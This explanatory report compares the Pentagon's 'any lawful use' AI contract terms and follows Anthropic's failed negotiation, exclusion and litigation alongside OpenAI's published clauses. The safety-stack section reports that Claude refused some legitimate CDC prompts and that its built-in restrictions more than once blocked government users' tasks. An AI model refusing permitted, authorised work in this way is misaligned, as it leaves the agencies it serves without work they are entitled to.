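# Google's classified Pentagon agreement compared with the terms of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic

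## How AI companies came to supply the Pentagon, and what "any lawful use" means

The Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, buys large language models, the programs behind chatbots, from the companies that sell them to the public. These models generate text and can carry out tasks on a computer. The government has called the department the Department of War since September 2025, and recent documents use that name. In 2026 the Pentagon told its AI suppliers to accept one contract standard, "any lawful use", under which the military may use a model for anything the law permits. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed agreements for the closed government networks that carry classified information. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to give up two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, and President Trump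 ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

The military continued to rely on Claude for some time after the break. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and cited press reports that it was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. The litigation also continues. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a full federal appeals court would probably rehear Anthropic's challenge.

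Most of the contract text remains secret. The public knows about it from court findings, documents that journalists obtained by suing, the companies' own statements and press accounts with unnamed sources. These sources vary in reliability. A fact that neither side disputed in court is fairly solid, whereas a company summarising its own secret contract has an incentive to choose the flattering clauses.

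### How a model reaches a classified network

Claude was the first of these models on a classified network. According to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024), the three companies arranged for agencies to use Claude within a system run by Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, on Amazon's cloud. The system was rated Impact Level 6 on the Pentagon's scale for deciding what data a cloud system may hold. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, Level 5 is the top rating for sensitive but unclassified information, Level 6 covers classified data, and Level 7 covers top secret material.

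The fullest public account of how an AI company supplies the Pentagon is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), one of two major rulings on Anthropic's exclusion. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the company a Top Secret facility clearance. Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the model's security and run their own evaluations, giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its behaviour with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise these tests.

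After that, the supplier has little further role. A deployed Claude model is static, and Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model rather than patch the old one, and the new model goes through the tests again. The government first argued that Anthropic might have a back door into its deployed models, but dropped the argument during the case. The finding concerns only Anthropic, and another supplier could negotiate closer involvement.

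Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. According to the court decision reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Claude Gov can analyse documents marked "Top Secret" and has different safeguards from the civilian models.

A company needs authorisation as well as a signed agreement to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. When the Pentagon announced classified-network deals with eight companies in May 2026, DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight already had that authorisation, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions.

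### Three places for a limit

A supplier that wants to prevent certain uses of its model can write the limits into the contract, train them into the model, or build them into the software around the model.

The usage policy is the contractual limit on what a customer may do. Anthropic wrote a special version for defence work, and the Pentagon's platform partners agreed to it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 this version was looser than the commercial one. It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy a purely contractual limit because Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the military used Claude.

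A company can limit what a model will do through training. The D.C. Circuit's 2026 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes how Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude on a "constitution", a written set of principles on matters such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. A model trained this way may decline a request (engineers call this a "refusal"). A contract that allows the customer to make the request does not by itself change the model's response.

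Filters and monitoring are separate software. On the commercial version of Claude, they detect in real time activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and they can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a reduced version, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot read the scores.

A company's safety stack consists of trained refusals, filters and monitoring, and it can block a government customer's legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to get the agency a suitable configuration. The episode shows why contractual permission may not be enough for a military buyer, since the safety stack can still block a lawful and authorised request. Trained limits stay in the model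 even on a network the supplier cannot see, but the supplier must rely on the customer to observe the contractual limits and, in practice, to admit to breaking them.

### The July 2025 agreements

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, under which the government may spend up to $200 million on each company. The stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", chains of tasks that a model carries out with little step-by-step instruction. Military staff could already use commercial models through an Army workspace and data platforms such as the Maven Smart System, but the new awards put the developers under direct contract with the Pentagon.

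Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement", a type of contract that lets the Pentagon fund experimental work outside many of the normal procurement rules. OpenAI's award, which the Pentagon announced before the other three, took the same form. DefenseScoop reported that it covered work in both "warfighting and enterprise domains" and had an estimated completion date of July 2026. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the Pentagon did not specify which missions the programme would support, although it had elsewhere mentioned intelligence analysis, logistics and data collection.

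The Intercept, a news site, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained over 400 pages of contract paperwork, much of it heavily redacted. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, each of the four companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage" or military decision-making, in fields from logistics to warfighting. All four agreements also included a clause on sharing information in both directions. The Pentagon could give the companies test data, briefings on operational missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on Pentagon strategy and brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was heading. Their engineers and policy staff would also join tabletop exercises, which are simulations of real situations.

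The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own coming models, so that the military would avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest, and that the labs' forecasts so far had been backed by little evidence. Her point about independence is fair, though a developer knows things about an unreleased model that no outsider can. The clause would be more worrying if the Pentagon had no other source of advice, but according to the court record, it runs its own tests before it approves a Claude model for operations.

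The contracts list "autonomous systems" among the areas in which the companies would refine their models. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, argued that this casts doubt on the limits the same companies later advertised. The phrase is too broad to support that conclusion, because it covers unarmed vehicles and software agents as well as fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. The documents are better evidence of how closely the companies and the military meant to work together than of what any company had agreed to forbid. Later amendments added more products to the list, and the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

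### GenAI.mil and the memorandum of 9 January 2026

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes it as a custom-built platform that offers commercial models to the department's three million personnel. It runs at Impact Level 5, so it handles sensitive but unclassified work. The Pentagon says more than 1.3 million people had used it within five months.

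The argument over lawful use began with this platform. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on it, and the Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and to allow "all lawful uses" instead. (DefenseScoop lists Anthropic among the platform's original partners. The court record, which describes a deployment still under negotiation, is the better authority.)

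Secretary Pete Hegseth then made the demand a general rule in a six-page memorandum, signed on 9 January 2026, which the Department of War (2026) issued as *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. It was one of three memoranda that day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's alert to contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), and Hegseth followed them with a speech on 12 January. At SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, he also announced plans to put models such as Grok on classified and unclassified networks, as Annett and Giordano recount in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

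Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what its makers and users intend. The contract order comes near the end, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". There he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment 180 days, until about 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the department buys AI services, including contracts for unclassified networks and contracts with companies other than the four large developers.

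Hegseth did not supply wording for the clause, define "lawful" or name the official who would settle a disagreement about it. The wording has varied since. Pentagon officials spoke of "all lawful uses" to Anthropic and of "lawful operational use" when they announced the May agreements. The memorandum is narrower on the safety stack than on contracts. It rules out models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, but it does not include a general ban on models refusing lawful requests.

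### When the law is the only limit

Neither kind of contract allows the military to use a model illegally. They differ on lawful uses that the supplier objects to.

The government can buy personal information, known as commercially available data, from private firms, often without a warrant. An intelligence office might buy phone location records covering a whole American city and ask a model to work out each resident's daily movements. A contract for any lawful use permits this work if government lawyers conclude that the purchase and the analysis are legal, while a usage policy that forbids mass surveillance of Americans prohibits it whatever the lawyers conclude. On a classified network the supplier would probably not learn of the project under either contract, but under the usage policy the project would still be a breach, which would give an official who knew the terms a reason to stop.

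A usage policy can also address whether the model is good enough for the job, which the law may not. Anthropic's rules covered applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". A commander may have full legal authority for an operation even when the model makes too many mistakes to carry it out.

Toh and Mullins report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has argued that one private supplier cannot be left to set the military's rules. Voters can remove a government and Congress can change the law, but the public does not elect a company's chief executive. Commanders also need to know before an operation starts whether a tool will be available throughout. These are good reasons for the government to make the final decisions about military operations, but weaker reasons to treat existing law as a sufficient limit, because legislators wrote much of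 it before anyone could analyse the movements of a city's residents in an afternoon.

The uses permitted under this standard can also grow or shrink without any change to the contract, as Congress or the courts loosen or tighten the law. Some of the rules that govern the military are only departmental policy, which the department can change itself. In the same memorandum, Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements that slow the fielding of AI. A company that accepts any lawful use is therefore agreeing to future rules as well as present ones, and the government will usually be the first to interpret them.

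### Timeline

- 14 July 2025: The Pentagon announces prototype awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- December 2025: The Pentagon launches GenAI.mil.
- 9 January 2026: Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.
- 27 February 2026: Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; OpenAI reportedly concludes its classified-network deal.
- 28 April 2026: The Guardian reports on Google's classified agreement.
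- 1 May 2026: The Pentagon announces classified-network agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, by then xAI's owner.
- 27 August 2026: A federal district court in California rules for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- 25 September 2026: The D.C. Circuit upholds a separate exclusion of Anthropic under a different statute.
- 13 October 2026: Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case; the request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

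## Anthropic's two prohibitions and the failed negotiation

The military had used Claude under Anthropic's restrictions for more than a year before the Pentagon objected to them. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit, dates the change to September 2025, during the talks about GenAI.mil. The negotiation that followed lasted about six months and ended in two lawsuits. The California court record is the best guide to it because it includes emails between the two negotiators. A conversation about a missile attack and a question about the capture of Venezuela's president became points of conflict in the talks, though both episodes are known mainly from unnamed officials.

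### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

Anthropic responded to the demand for all lawful uses by agreeing to drop most of its restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, but the court's statement of undisputed facts does not list the ones it dropped. From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, argued over the two remaining restrictions by email and exchanged draft contract language.

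Both prohibitions still allowed much military and intelligence work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the public refusal of 26 February, Amodei supported using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. He also called partially autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which "take humans out of the loop entirely". The D.C. Circuit gave the example that Claude could identify an object as a military target, determine that it meets the criteria for an attack, and launch the weapon.

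### Anthropic's reasons

Amodei argued that the law on surveillance was out of date. His example was the government's purchase of commercially available data, which a capable model can turn into a detailed picture of a person's life. He accepted that some of this was legal, so a promise to obey the law did not satisfy him.

He also gave Michael a technical reason, which was that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". For example, if an analyst asked it to trace a foreign suspect's contacts, it might search the records of thousands of Americans whom nobody had meant to investigate.

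Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Amodei wrote that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and Anthropic's lawyers later stressed that an error could kill American service members or civilians. He also wrote that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. Still, he wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but according to Amodei, the Pentagon had not accepted.

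More capable models would therefore weaken the reliability argument for prohibiting autonomous weapons, but not the case for prohibiting mass surveillance, which they would make cheaper and more thorough.

Unreliability is arguably a reason for testing rather than a contractual ban, since the Pentagon evaluates each Claude model and can decline to field a weapon that fails. Amodei said Anthropic would not knowingly provide a product that put troops and civilians at risk. In an email of 15 January he told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. Test results would not remove the company's other reason, which was that giving up these limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

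### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument, made by Michael, was that a private supplier should not set the military's rules. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the same point in an April post, writing that military authority and operational control belong to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

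This argument applies whether or not Anthropic's limits were good. If suppliers may set their own exceptions, the military has to work within the combined policies of all its suppliers, and a new chief executive or a nervous board can change those policies. People who welcome a ban on mass surveillance might object to a supplier that refused to let its model help defend a particular ally.

The other argument concerned planning. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote of the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". Joel Thayer is a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the government. A Pentagon official told the news site Semafor that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception."

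A missile defence battery that fires without a person approving each shot selects and attacks its own targets, so by Amodei's definition it is a fully autonomous weapon. Anthropic was willing to make an exception for missile defence, but somebody would then have to decide whether the exception also covered a system that shoots down drones over a foreign city, or one that destroys a missile launcher before it fires. Michael told Amodei that there was "no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

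The uncertainty was more serious because the Pentagon depended on Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael's account of when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become and saw the risk of losing access. The D.C. Circuit later gave weight to the same worry, noting that restrictions inside Claude had more than once stopped it from performing government users' tasks.

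Anthropic conceded much of the argument about authority. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions, not private companies, and that the Pentagon was free to choose suppliers closer to its own views. He offered several times to help move the military to another model. The two sides still disagreed about whether refusing to sell a product for a particular purpose amounts to making a military decision. Normally it does not, because the buyer can go elsewhere. The refusal comes closer to a veto when the military already uses the product in its operations and no substitute is ready, but only until a competitor catches up. The authority argument therefore strongly supports ending a contract, but gives less support for forcing a supplier to change its terms. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made a similar point at the time: "The solution to that problem is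 to cancel the contract."

The planning argument is harder to answer. A contract for any lawful use has doubtful cases too, but government lawyers can settle them without consulting a company. This gives commanders certainty, but it also means nobody outside the government gets a say. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no military operation that the restrictions had obstructed. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, which weakens his statement as evidence, but the government did not point to a mission that either prohibition had stopped.

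The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on 26 February that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post report. If so, the prohibitions would have restricted the military little in practice, and the dispute was largely over who would control future decisions. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw AI weapons policy in the Biden administration, thought the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic to be a reliable vendor and that Anthropic feared misuse of its technology.

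### The disputed phone call

Much of the Pentagon's distrust went back to a conversation about missiles. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Michael asked Amodei in early December whether Anthropic would refuse to help if its models could stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence.

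The Philadelphia Inquirer gave a different account, in which the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting took place in January. A defence official described Amodei's reply as an invitation to call the company and work it out. Anthropic called the story "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence.

Michael later put a related claim before the court under his own name. In his memorandum of 2 March, which justified the supply chain risk designation, he wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He explained this in his declaration of 24 March, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the red lines. Anthropic denies having asked for any approval role.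 The district court found no evidence that the company had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policies, and treated the remark as an offer to allow exceptions.

Michael's declaration is better evidence than the anonymous stories, which disagree about the weapon and the month, but he was a party to the dispute and was describing a conversation from more than three months before. Both sides may also have been describing the same offer. If a contract forbids a category of use but the supplier is willing to consider exceptions, the customer has to ask for them. Anthropic could regard that as flexibility, while an officer responsible for air defence would reasonably object that there would be no time to call. Writing an exception for missile defence into the contract would have covered that case, but not an emergency that neither side had foreseen.

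### The question to Palantir

In January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Albergotti reports that an Anthropic employee later asked Palantir, whose system included Claude, about the model's role in the raid. A senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern.

The court papers appear to describe the same episode, although they do not name the operation or Palantir. Michael wrote in his memorandum that, during active military operations, Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use of Claude that its existing terms clearly permitted. In a later declaration, he traced this to a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. The district court noted that the administrative record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the work, about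 law or morality, or about something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the operation. The government did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the orders of 27 February, that Anthropic did not object to the use.

The D.C. Circuit gave the episode much more weight. In its September ruling, the court described a dispute over whether the contractual prohibitions barred Claude's use in an overseas operation, which left the Pentagon uncertain whether the model "would perform as needed and intended". The court had been more cautious in its April order, which appears in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. It referred then to a recent disagreement about uses that the Pentagon "claimed were permitted" under the policy.

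On the known facts, Anthropic asked a question and had no way of seeing what its product had done. This is weak evidence that it would interfere with a mission, but it supports the Pentagon's point about uncertainty somewhat better, because even a question can alarm a contractor during an operation if the contract contains exceptions the supplier might invoke.

### From the January emails to the ultimatum

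The emails, which became public on 30 June, show the positions hardening. In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped Anthropic was closer to a "revised POV", and Amodei restated the two limits. Michael called them "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". Amodei replied to the demand for all lawful uses by pointing out that American law permits some domestic surveillance. *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces an email of 15 February in which Amodei, still trying to repair misunderstandings, told Michael that some of Anthropic's intent might have "gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language".

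Michael had a possible conflict of interest. The Next Web, citing reports by the Guardian and ProPublica, says he held stock in xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, as well as other AI investments. The xAI stock is a fair reason to examine his role, though Hegseth had already made the same demand of every AI supplier.

Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and discussed the subject in a New York Times interview on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Anthropic and the White House also disagreed over AI policy. Anthropic had promoted a state AI safety bill while the White House was trying to override such laws, and Amodei had attacked the administration's policy on selling chips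 to China. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies the military use of AI, told the Washington Post that the dispute was "as much of a political fight as a military use issue".

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, gave an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute. In her account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

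If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or it might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory". The designation required Hegseth to find that Anthropic's products endangered national security, while the production order would have treated them as essential to it. Hegseth could still use both as bargaining threats, since he needed to carry out only one. Legal experts disagreed about whether the act could be used in this way, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

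Amodei refused in the statement of 26 February, writing that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He repeated the offer of an orderly transition and said that Claude would remain available for as long as the Pentagon needed it, on the terms Anthropic had proposed. That night Michael accused him on X of having a "God-complex" and of wanting to personally control the US military.

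### What removal meant in February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War". He threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic" and wrote that the company would continue to serve the Pentagon for no more than six months.

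On 27 February the Pentagon began phasing out Claude, planning to finish around the end of August, and it expected Anthropic to keep supplying the model until then. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which would have been by 1 September.

Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform. The Treasury no longer had access to them by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause projects it funded that used Anthropic's models.

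The effect on contractors was narrower than Hegseth's post suggested. The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, excluded the company as a contractor or subcontractor in purchases for national security systems. Amodei told customers in his 5 March statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), that the designation covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Government lawyers later took a similar view in the California case, telling the court that the directives did not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note from the law firm Wiley. A contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told it not to. The courts have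 not agreed on whether the punishment as a whole was lawful.

### "Very close"

The negotiation continued after the orders. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about Anthropic's latest draft. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he hoped the new wording would work because he was running out of time. Two days earlier he had signed the memorandum that called Anthropic a "hostile party" and an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth's formal determination was dated 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it later on 4 March.

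The district court found Michael's two positions hard to reconcile. It concluded that officials had been pursuing both a contract and a public punishment, and would probably have made a quiet deal after the punishment. The government argued that its willingness to keep talking showed it was not retaliating against Anthropic for the company's public statements.

It is uncertain whether a deal was near. Michael had an interest in sounding hopeful, and shortly before the designation Amodei had complained that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". But on 5 March Amodei said that the two sides had held productive conversations over the previous several days about work that respected the two exceptions, and about a smooth transition if they could not agree.

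In the same statement he tried to answer the charge that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. He wrote that the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and that no private company should take part in operational decisions. He also offered to supply Claude at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed it.

He also apologised for the tone of a leaked message he had written to employees within hours of the orders of 27 February. In it he called the protections in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. Anthropic filed its two lawsuits on 9 March.

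## OpenAI's agreement of February 2026 and its amendment

On 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported on a memo to staff from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He wrote that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, against mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Late that evening, a few hours after Trump and Hegseth moved to exclude Anthropic, Altman announced on X that OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. The Pentagon and OpenAI had begun working on the deal while the talks with Anthropic were failing.

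According to released documents described in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI signed a new version of its 2025 prototype contract that extended the use of its services to classified networks on 27 February. One legible clause lets OpenAI place engineers with military units, including combatant commands. The government blacked out an entire section headed "System Oversight". The Intercept did not quote any wording on surveillance or weapons from the released pages, so on those subjects the public depends on extracts that OpenAI chose to publish.

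In his announcement, Altman named "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems" as one of the company's principles. This does not require a person to approve each target, since a commander can be responsible for an attack without having done so. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) noted that the principle stopped short of Anthropic's limit and closely followed existing Pentagon policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

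### The clauses published on 28 February

The next day OpenAI published two paragraphs of contract wording in a blog post, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The first sentence lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", the permission Hegseth had demanded from every supplier. Use must also be "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026), a clause-by-clause reading for the research company Answer.AI, argues that these conditions add little. The Pentagon decides its own operational requirements, and since no established protocols exist for such systems, it could probably write those too.

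The system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no such rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the prohibition does not cover it. The same sentence bars the system from taking over other "high-stakes decisions" that those rules say a person must approve. The paragraph also cites Directive 3000.09 (25 January 2023 version), the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, under which AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment.

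Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that helped The Intercept sue for the contracts, concluded that nothing in the weapons wording "does anything at all to constrain" the Pentagon. Senator Elizabeth Warren repeated that judgement in a July letter asking seven other suppliers for their contracts (Warren, 2026). The judgement is slightly too strong, because if a contract includes a legal duty, violating that duty also breaches the contract, and OpenAI says it could then terminate the agreement. This gives the company some leverage over illegal uses but none over legal ones.

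The intelligence clause requires the Pentagon's "handling of private information" to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, the National Security Act, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering. The Pentagon must also follow its own directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". The next sentence rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". Monitoring that follows the listed authorities is arguably constrained, and therefore allowed. The digital rights group EFF called qualifiers of this kind "weasel words".

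The last clause forbids using the models for domestic law enforcement, "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That 1878 act restricts the use of the armed forces to enforce civilian law, but other statutes make exceptions to it. The best known is the Insurrection Act, which lets a president send troops to put down unrest. Soldiers deployed under it could use OpenAI's models without breaching this clause.

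The February text contains no prohibition that clearly goes beyond what the law or Pentagon policy already required. OpenAI did not really dispute this. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had "accepted the 'all lawful uses' language" but had required the Pentagon to put the relevant laws into the contract (Glover, *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, 2026). A State Department official also described the contract as permitting "all lawful use" (University of Minnesota Law School, *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon's Deal With OpenAI*, 2026).

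### What the March amendment added

The deal was unpopular with many users and some OpenAI staff. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote publicly that he did not think it "was worth it", and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics and hardware work, resigned on 7 March. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman told employees OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He had gone back to Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the contract.

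Much of the criticism concerned commercially available data. The February clause mentioned only "private information", which might not include phone location records or browsing histories sold by brokers. OpenAI's staff had struggled to explain how the contract dealt with such data. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes Mulligan as conceding that "we can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets". She still maintained that the contract banned mass domestic surveillance, but did not respond when Transformer asked where it did so. She also told an X user that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to obtain or analyse such data at scale. The Pentagon had earlier told Senator Ron Wyden that Defense Intelligence Agency lawyers had approved purchases of location data.

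On 2 March, OpenAI announced two new sentences in the agreement. Under the first, which begins by referring to applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", which may allow incidental surveillance of Americans. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI still called the wording "a significant improvement" on the issue of surveillance, but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons.

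OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies would not use the service without a new agreement. Mulligan named the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. This exclusion is not in the two sentences OpenAI published, and The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* found it unclear whether any binding text contains it. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told the site he did not believe it was in the contract. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Mulligan had promised a fuller explanation of the terms, but on 3 March she told an X user that she was not "obligated to share contract language".

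### Whether anyone signed it

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing sources familiar with the deal, reported that the two sides had agreed on the new wording but had not formally signed it. OpenAI's own post stated more firmly that the two sides had "worked together to add additional language to our agreement". On 4 March Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said that the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports her remark and mentions a three-month implementation period for settling open questions, including technical safety mechanisms and particular deployments.

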